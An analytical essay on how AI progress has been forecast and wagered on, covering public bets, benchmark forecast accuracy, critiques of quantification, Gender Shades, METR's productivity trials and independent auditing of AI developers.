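Researchers can also score people who state probabilities without betting. Moss compared his curves using the Brier score, which gives a forecast of *p* a score of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a question on which their views of AI progress would give different answers. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. They settled on whether, by 2025, an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

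The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same milestone in a tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The scores below treat Christiano's and Yudkowsky's limits as exact forecasts:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if there had been no gold |
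|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single Brier score means little, because someone who always forecasts 50% wins this question without knowing anything. Over 100 questions of which eight come true, always forecasting 8% gives an average score of 0.07 and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, where lower is better.

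Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this kind of question. If there had been no gold, they should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. Neither system solved the sixth problem, and Christiano had separately put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest one.

Even this outcome left room for argument. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about how strictly to read a condition that the AI had to exist before the contest. One worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might admit to losing the bet as written but claim to have been right in spirit.

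### The main bets and offers

| Parties | Claim and deadline | Stakes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | $20,000 to charity | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021–22 | AI capable of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Reputation | Gold in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky |
| Marcus and Wadhwa's offer to Musk, 2022 | AGI by 2029 | $500,000 | Musk didn't accept |
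| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | AI masters complicated image prompts by June 2025 | $100 | Alexander won |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | AI gets an A on five of six economics exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 | Open, but Caplan expects to lose |
| Marcus and Hankejh's offer to Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | $10 million | Musk didn't accept, and the date passed without such an AI |
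| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 from Brundage or $2,000 from Marcus, to charity | Open |
| deBoer's offer to Alexander, 2026 | The US economy stays "normal" until 14 February 2029 | $5,000 | Alexander proposed 2036 instead |
| MacAskill and two others against Moll and Ho, 2026 | A 15% jump in US GDP per person by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | Open |

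*Bet 1* (2002) on Long Bets is a wager between Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The Electronic Frontier Foundation would benefit if Kapor wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) explains the rules, which make the test much harder than most versions. Three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece.

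The bet's rules have kept several premature claims from settling it. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, convinced a third of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* notes that the bet can only be decided by a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers it. A language model could therefore pass other tests for years without settling the bet.

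Alexander's bet with Vitor, one of his commenters, was about whether image generators could put every object in a picture where the prompt says it should be, a skill called compositionality. A typical prompt asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander announced a win within three months, but withdrew it when readers pointed out errors in the pictures. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode about the final result is therefore called "Now I Really Won That AI Bet". Alexander (2025) reports that leading image generators still fell short in January 2024 and that ChatGPT 4o met the terms in June 2025, winning him the bet in the month it ran out.

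### Forecasts of test scores were mostly too low

The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 20 of his public bets that had come due, by his count on Econlib, when he bet against AI. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold, and bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest exams by 2029. One of his readers objected that anyone who applies this base rate will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that changes the world.

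Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and equivalent to the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed me" and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the questions from his blog post, though friends assured him that it hadn't. A new exam that autumn was a better check, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90.

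Barnett had been on the losing side of a similar bet. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The milestones included high scores on three benchmarks, Olympiad gold, a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They would win if no more than one milestone was reached by the end of 2025. Both paid up early. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the explanation for the expected loss was that they had given too little weight to past trends. Extrapolating the test scores would have given them a better forecast.

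Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks at yearly intervals. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the actual best was 50%. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the actual results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress.

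In the larger 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts again underestimated AI progress, though the experts did better. On MATH and two other benchmarks, superforecasters had given progress as fast as what happened a 7% to 20% chance, and experts had given it 21% to 44%. Over the whole tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how worried they were about AI in the long run. Its later panel, which surveys experts repeatedly, seems to have the same bias. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

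Benchmark forecasts can also be too high. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of November. A self-assessment of the scenario's 2025 predictions found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though later estimates put it higher. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028.

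*AI 2027* may have missed its SWE-bench forecast partly because of flaws in the test. OpenAI's audit implies that a model without prior knowledge of the answers might never have reached 85%, and that a later model that did reach it might have memorized them.

For 2025, superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress. The Wharton sigmoid, fitted to METR's data, failed within months, as did milder forecasts based on METR's older doubling time. Simple trend extrapolation was more accurate than either the sceptical forecasts or the *AI 2027* scenario, but it still gave estimates that were too low when progress sped up.

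### Predictions about products and jobs were often too early

Extrapolators have a worse record when they predict what people will do with AI. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated claims by named people and rates their accuracy. It rated as false a prediction that a successor to the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, thought a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, looked likely in 2025. His prediction was rated "likely false".

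Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September at the latest. Fredrik deBoer, who writes about politics and the media, cites this prediction as evidence that nobody should treat Amodei as an oracle. In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Amodei's company, Anthropic, said Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged. Anthropic had not reached 90%, but it was far closer than deBoer's dismissal suggests. The next such test is a February 2026 claim by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, that AI would fully automate most white-collar computer tasks within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). That period ends in August 2027.

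Elon Musk has made some of the boldest predictions about AI but has not accepted the bets offered against them. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) offered him a wager after he told Jack Dorsey that AGI would probably exist by 2029. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus made another offer, which the investor Damion Hankejh raised to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus would have won that bet, but Musk never accepted it, so his failed prediction cost him no money. His silence proves little, since a billionaire has little reason to spend time on a bet with a critic.

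Sceptics' predictions about products are harder to score. Marcus publishes yearly lists and marks them himself. The person who set up Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* called his marks for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and chose to resolve the newer list by general consensus. One claim on that list is that specialised models will still beat chatbots in many fields, and its score depends heavily on who decides what counts as "many".

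The bet between Marcus and Brundage avoids some of this vagueness. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges both men accept decides that AI can do at least eight. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others require expert skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or work at the very top of a profession. The bet allows up to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

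Brundage will pay $20,000 if he loses and Marcus will pay $2,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000). To win, he needs AI to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays or make Nobel-quality discoveries, with little or no human help, because the other seven tasks in the bet aren't enough. If AI were certain to do those seven, and the three harder tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55% for Brundage to break even. In January 2025, forecasters gave him a 17% chance on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

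The odds are weaker evidence of what the bettors believe than these figures imply. Both men promised to give the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. He could accept 10 to 1 while being almost certain of winning.

### Economic bets are mostly unsettled

deBoer offered his wager to Alexander in February 2026. He chose the economy because people can move the goalposts on words like "AGI" but not so easily on unemployment figures. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029. They include:

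- unemployment no higher than 18%
- real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026
- productivity growth no higher than 8% in any year
- no more than a 35% fall in professional and business services jobs
- no occupational category losing half its jobs

Some of these limits are very wide. GDP growth of 35% in three years is 10.5% a year, far faster than the United States has grown in recent decades, so deBoer could win even during an economic revolution. The condition on occupations is much tighter. A "category" might be as small as interpreters and translators, so Alexander could win without anything like the upheaval deBoer denies. One trader refused to bet for this reason. In a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained his limits by saying he had struggled to find ones that a disaster unrelated to AI would not break. Unemployment reached about 15% during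 the pandemic, for example.

Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few years more, and that he would take the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. That complaint is fair when made about people who talk as if the upheaval were two years away. It is weaker against Alexander, whose reply is consistent with a median in the 2030s, though his work on *AI 2027* gave readers reason to expect something sooner. Refusing a bet at equal stakes shows only that someone thinks the chance is below half. If Alexander put the chance of upheaval by 2029 at 25%, he could have offered $1,000 against deBoer's $3,000.

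Manifold's traders gave deBoer a 61% chance in February 2026, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60%, though Kling expected many or all of the limits to break within six to eight years. An account running on Claude Opus 4.6 commented on the market and put deBoer's chances at 85–90%. In April, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* had a separate price for each condition, the lowest being 71% for the one about occupations. Multiplying just five of the prices (86%, 85%, 85%, 78% and 71%) gives 34%, so either the traders expected the conditions to fail together or their play-money prices were inconsistent.

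Several people who accept that AI capabilities are rising steeply side with the sceptics on the economy. The forum writer zeshen (*zeshen's Shortform*) sides with deBoer on every condition except the one on occupations. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, bets that US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original time-horizon paper, commented that he would probably take Grilo's side. He argued that robots would still be limited to short tasks and that AI companies could afford to keep hiring people.

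Bets on an AI bust have gone no better than predictions of mass unemployment. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three conditions are met, and otherwise pays $5,000. One condition is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Fortune reported in August 2026 that this revenue was $89 billion in the latest quarter.

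The longest wager covers both a boom and a catastrophe. Caplan sets out the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, at any point by the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, but that history doesn't show that either side has already won this bet.

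### People who changed their minds

Caplan is the clearest case of a sceptic who changed his mind over test scores. Another such sceptic wrote *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 LessWrong post arguing that METR's line had few points on it and did not justify expecting AGI before 2030. Asked what would change his view, he named new insights from language models and METR's results holding up. The post now carries the note "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" His reversal is more informative than most because he had said beforehand what would persuade him.

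Some forecasts have also moved towards longer timelines. In the comments on that post, an *AI 2027* author said his median date for AGI had been 2027 when they began writing and was now 2028. He said he had felt "slightly relieved" by METR's chart, though most of the change had other causes. By November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was again expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Yudkowsky was right to expect a surprise at the Olympiad, but people who lengthened their timelines after slower-than-expected progress in 2025 were also responding sensibly to evidence.

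### Objections to betting

Caplan defends betting with the Bettor's Oath, which Metaculus quotes. Someone who takes it promises to bet on their words when challenged, "refine them, or recant". The main benefit comes before anyone wins, because bettors have to specify what would prove them wrong. deBoer had complained about AI hype for months, and for the wager he had to write down 17 such things.

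The most practical objection is that bettors choose questions that are easy to win or easy to settle. A reader asked Caplan whether his record came from picking obviously irrational public statements. Someone who takes only bets they are 95% sure of winning has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row, so a perfect record can come from careful selection as well as superior judgement. Questions that are easy to settle can also miss the dispute. Caplan won a bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, but Britain left on 31 January 2020. One reader pointed out that the disagreement had been about whether the EU was collapsing.

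Scored forecasts have the same problem. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, so the scores left out more than a third, including those about the more distant future.

People who expect catastrophe also can't collect winnings after human extinction, but they can arrange to be paid first. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Doubling in 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2%, he would owe only $129, so the bet is worth taking only if he puts the chance of survival below 129/200, or 65%. If he could borrow only at 5.5% or more, the bet is no evidence about his beliefs. The bet is a public commitment,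 but an outsider can't infer a probability from it without knowing his finances.

Financial market prices are bets too, and they are just as hard to interpret. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that interest rates would be much higher if AGI were close. A commenter answered that large investors weren't thinking about AGI at all, and that people who had bet on AI shares had done very well. The post's author had made money on Nvidia while doubting that AGI was near, and he thought this gain proved nothing.

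deBoer objects to the custom itself. The subtitle of deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says a bet is "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". He wants people to "prove, don't predict", and holds that those who make extraordinary claims carry the burden of proof. Others on his side add that betting is a trader's habit, reasonable among people who wager for a living and odd as a condition for being heard. They have a point, since a good argument is no better for having $5,000 behind it. But deBoer also writes that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. That is a prediction, and it would have done badly on benchmarks.

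Tyler Cowen, an economist who lost a bet to Caplan over unemployment, complained that the end of a bet becomes about the relative status of those involved, according to a reader who quotes him in a comment on *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (Caplan, 2016). Another reader thought this sounded like sour grapes. Cowen's point holds whatever his motives, because people who fear humiliation are less likely to admit that they were wrong.

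STS scholars have written little about AI bets, but their work suggests deeper objections to them. The officials Porter studied adopted strict rules because strangers didn't trust them, whereas most AI bettors rely on trust. The terms of the growth bet call it an "honor commitment backed by reputation", with no money held in advance, and Caplan marks the exams that decide his own bet. Such betting works among people who already know and trust each other, as Ahmed and her colleagues would expect of a close-knit community. It is less open to outsiders, such as a data labeller in Nairobi who has views about AI but can't spare $5,000.

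Sociologists who study expectations about technology also treat forecasts as ways to attract money and allies. A prediction can help a company raise billions in 2026 even if it turns out to be false in 2029, and forecast scores don't measure that effect. Bets also can't settle whether a company should build a data centre next to a town, so critics who refuse to bet on such questions aren't dodging a test. But critics who also say that AI can't do something, or won't be able to by a given year, have made a forecast that others can score.

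## What measurements could both sides trust?

Critics of quantification also produce numbers, and some of these have changed what companies and governments do. In *O “estatativismo” como uso militante da quantificação* (2021), the French sociologists Emmanuel Didier and Isabelle Bruno call this practice "statactivism" and define it as the use of statistics to criticise an authority and win some freedom from it. They argue against colleagues who reject numbers altogether, because rejecting them would leave a useful weapon to the powerful.

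### Critics who count

Bruno, Didier and Vitale's *Statactivism* describes two ways activists use numbers. Disclosure exposes something an institution hides or ignores, as when union members at France Télécom counted staff suicides to show the harm the company's management methods were doing. Affirmation uses a count to establish a group that official categories leave out, such as graduates in insecure creative jobs.

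Some statactivists produce a rival version of an official figure. In the early 1970s the CGT, a French trade union, thought that the official price index reflected what middle-class families bought, so it published an index based on workers' spending. Employers and unions used both indices in wage negotiations. The CGT's index lost influence in the late 1980s and was dropped in the 1990s. Didier and Bruno call this criticism reformist, because the CGT changed the basket of goods but kept the method. The index may have worked for a time because both sides agreed on how to calculate a price index, which let them bargain even though each figure was partisan.

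A better number isn't always enough to win a dispute. In 2009 protesters in Guadeloupe surveyed shop prices and took the results into talks with the French government. The figures gave them an advantage, but the government conceded most of their demands only after it had removed its negotiator and the protests had turned violent. In *Des chiffres en lutte*, a review of two books on the subject, Pilmis (2015) asks whether this liberating use of numbers already exists or is only a hope.

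Didier and Bruno also defend employees who quietly bend the rules when recording their own results. Campbell called this corruption of an indicator, but they see it as self-defence by people whose bosses judge them by numbers. Either way, an indicator is unreliable when those evaluated by it also report the results, whether they are police officers or AI companies.

### What happened after *Gender Shades*

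The best-known example in AI is the study of face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, began with two collections of photographs that researchers used as tests, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that label a face as male or female:

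| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on which faces are tested. An older collection that a US government agency released in 2015 was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and 4.4% darker-skinned women. If IBM's program had kept its error rate for each group, its overall error rate on that collection would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

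Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poorer photographs from African parliaments could explain the gap. They looked at the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones and included many people of each skin type, and found much the same pattern. Every South African portrait that Microsoft's program got wrong was of a darker-skinned woman. They didn't claim to know the cause, but suggested that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress as well as darker skin.

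They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies couldn't have trained on the portraits, which were still private.

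Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Two companies are a weak control group, but the difference suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve.

These figures were hard to dismiss because anyone could understand what counted as an error, the researchers reported each group separately, and they needed no special permission to test the programs, since the companies sold access to them. But the study was reformist, in Didier and Bruno's terms, because it accepted the companies' own task. Buolamwini and Gebru called the two-way sorting of faces "reductionist" but used it because that was what the programs did.

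### Defining "a month's work"

People agree far less about what "AI can do a month's work" means than about what counts as a mislabelled face. Wallach and colleagues' scheme helps by moving from a background concept to one explicit definition, then to a test and its results. Branford and Kraft illustrate it with mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model calculates accurately enough for a product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its abilities with a person's. A test can be valid for one purpose and useless for the other, so researchers have to choose the purpose and definition before they can check the test.

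The background concept of a month's work includes at least three different ideas. Suppose that a month is 20 eight-hour days, that a model gets any given day's work right 95% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent:

| Definition | Test | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| AI finishes a month-long project alone | Set it whole projects and mark the final product | It succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) |
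| AI does a month of work under supervision | Have a person check each day's work for an hour and redo what failed | The person spends about 28 hours instead of 160 |
| AI replaces someone in a job for a month | Compare teams with and without the model, including meetings, changes of plan and deciding what to do | The daily success rate can't settle it |

The same model fails at most month-long projects when it works alone, but saves a supervisor more than 80% of a month. To finish half of the projects alone, it would need to get 96.6% of its days right. A small gain in reliability could therefore raise its 50% time horizon past a month while changing the supervisor's workload very little.

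METR's definition is close to the one in the top row, but it also specifies that the month is the time a skilled newcomer would need. Someone worried about AI running research projects unsupervised has a good reason to choose METR's definition. An employer would usually care more about supervised work, and a labour economist about replacement. If the two sides wait for the results before choosing a definition, each can pick the one that supports what it already believed.

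Critics also object to reducing a varied set of behaviours to one figure. Johnson (2026), in the University of Sydney doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, argues for publishing the whole distribution of results along with the assumptions behind it. Johnson compared a Google model's answers with World Values Survey responses from many countries. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands'. A single score for "good values" would have hidden this. Extrapolators could similarly plot a separate time horizon for each kind of work with little extra effort, and software and computer use by sight would then appear as two lines far apart.

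### Hours saved

Time saved is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. A ten-point rise on a mathematics test depends partly on how many problems of each kind its writers happened to include. To measure time saved, researchers have to know how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial.

In July 2025 METR published a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large, familiar open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Estimates of AI's effect based on asking staff how much faster they feel can therefore be misleading.

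Sceptics quoted this result widely, but it came from a small group using early 2025 tools on work that suited AI badly. People who know a million lines of code well have less to gain from help. When METR ran a larger trial later that year, programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR itself distrusted the newer figures. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

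A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose that AI cuts half of someone's ten-hour tasks to four hours and doesn't help with the rest, saving 30% of the person's time. If the person keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 20%. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them, so this error probably grows just when extrapolators most want to see the trend.

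Speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up a whole project by the same factor. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI halves it, the researcher works 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only 1.67 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the other 60%.

Trials are therefore better for measuring how much AI helps now than for forecasting when it will do a month's work. They are slow, and two noisy results can't support a trend line. METR's task suite is faster to run on a new model and covers years of progress. A forecaster could use trials as an occasional check on whether rising horizons go along with actual time savings, ideally in the same kind of work.

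### Who pays, and who gets access

Trust in a measurement also depends on who controls it. When OpenAI secretly paid for FrontierMath, its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to Branford and Kraft. They also cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that staff had "fudged" Llama 4's benchmark results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests.

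Hiding some problems from the developer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model solves 60% of 100 problems its developer has seen and 45% of 50 the developer hasn't seen. The gap could look like an inflated score, but with so few problems, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve if the two sets were equally hard and the developer had done nothing wrong. An evaluator needs several hundred hidden problems to detect moderate cheating, and very hard problems are expensive to write.

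Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that were on sale, and they decided what to publish, although they gave the companies advance notice. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model, or study how fast a company's research is progressing, needs the company's permission and may have to accept cuts like those Anthropic made to METR's report. An evaluator who depends on access may also hesitate to publish something that would keep it from being invited back, even if nobody threatens it.

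Rules could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to admit auditors. The extrapolators behind *AI 2027* and the computer scientists behind "AI as Normal Technology" both support the idea. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) call for independent auditors to test leading models regularly during training and again at the end. They also want companies to disclose their safety measures, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers. They don't specify who would pay the auditors or who could remove material from a report. If the company chose and paid the auditor and could edit the report, the auditor would have much the same problem as a volunteer.

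### A joint statement

The statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found few. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a text, which the five other authors revised until it represented their views. They published it on 12 November 2025.

The authors agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but that in 2029 it might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website. They could accept both because a model can do well on average and still make mistakes that no travel agent would, such as booking the wrong city.

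They still disagreed about how to interpret the benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of them have poor construct validity, so a perfect score on a programming test wouldn't mean AI could do a programmer's job. The *AI 2027* team accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. They treat HCAST and RE-Bench, which METR uses, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own research.

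One part of the agreement has already weakened. All the authors expected that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Agreement about the next few years is useful, but a single new measurement can end it if one side finds the measurement more convincing than the other does.

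The group said that it was still working together on metrics that could show early which of the two futures was coming. A reader's question to the *AI 2027* authors suggests how hard that will be. The reader asked whether AI would still count as a normal technology if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still had to supply the ideas. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research could go at most 3.3 times as fast. The *AI 2027* authors could call that a step towards full automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor could point to the remaining 30% as the kind of bottleneck they had predicted. To separate the two views, a metric would have to track whether and how quickly that 30% was shrinking.

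### What each side would still refuse

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is unlikely to accept a measure that shows danger only once AI has spread through the economy. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, after which today's limits will no longer apply. If that is right, employment figures would show the danger too late. The group would want measurements from inside AI companies, even rough ones.

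Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a saturated benchmark or a month-long time horizon as proof that AI can do a job. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. But they have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both camps therefore have reason to care about an audited measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and finding no speed-up would be as informative as finding a large one.

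Some critics of quantification would refuse to let any capability measure decide what companies may build or where they may use it. Microsoft's program made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women's faces in 2018 than in 2017, but that is no reassurance to someone who doesn't want the police to scan faces at all.
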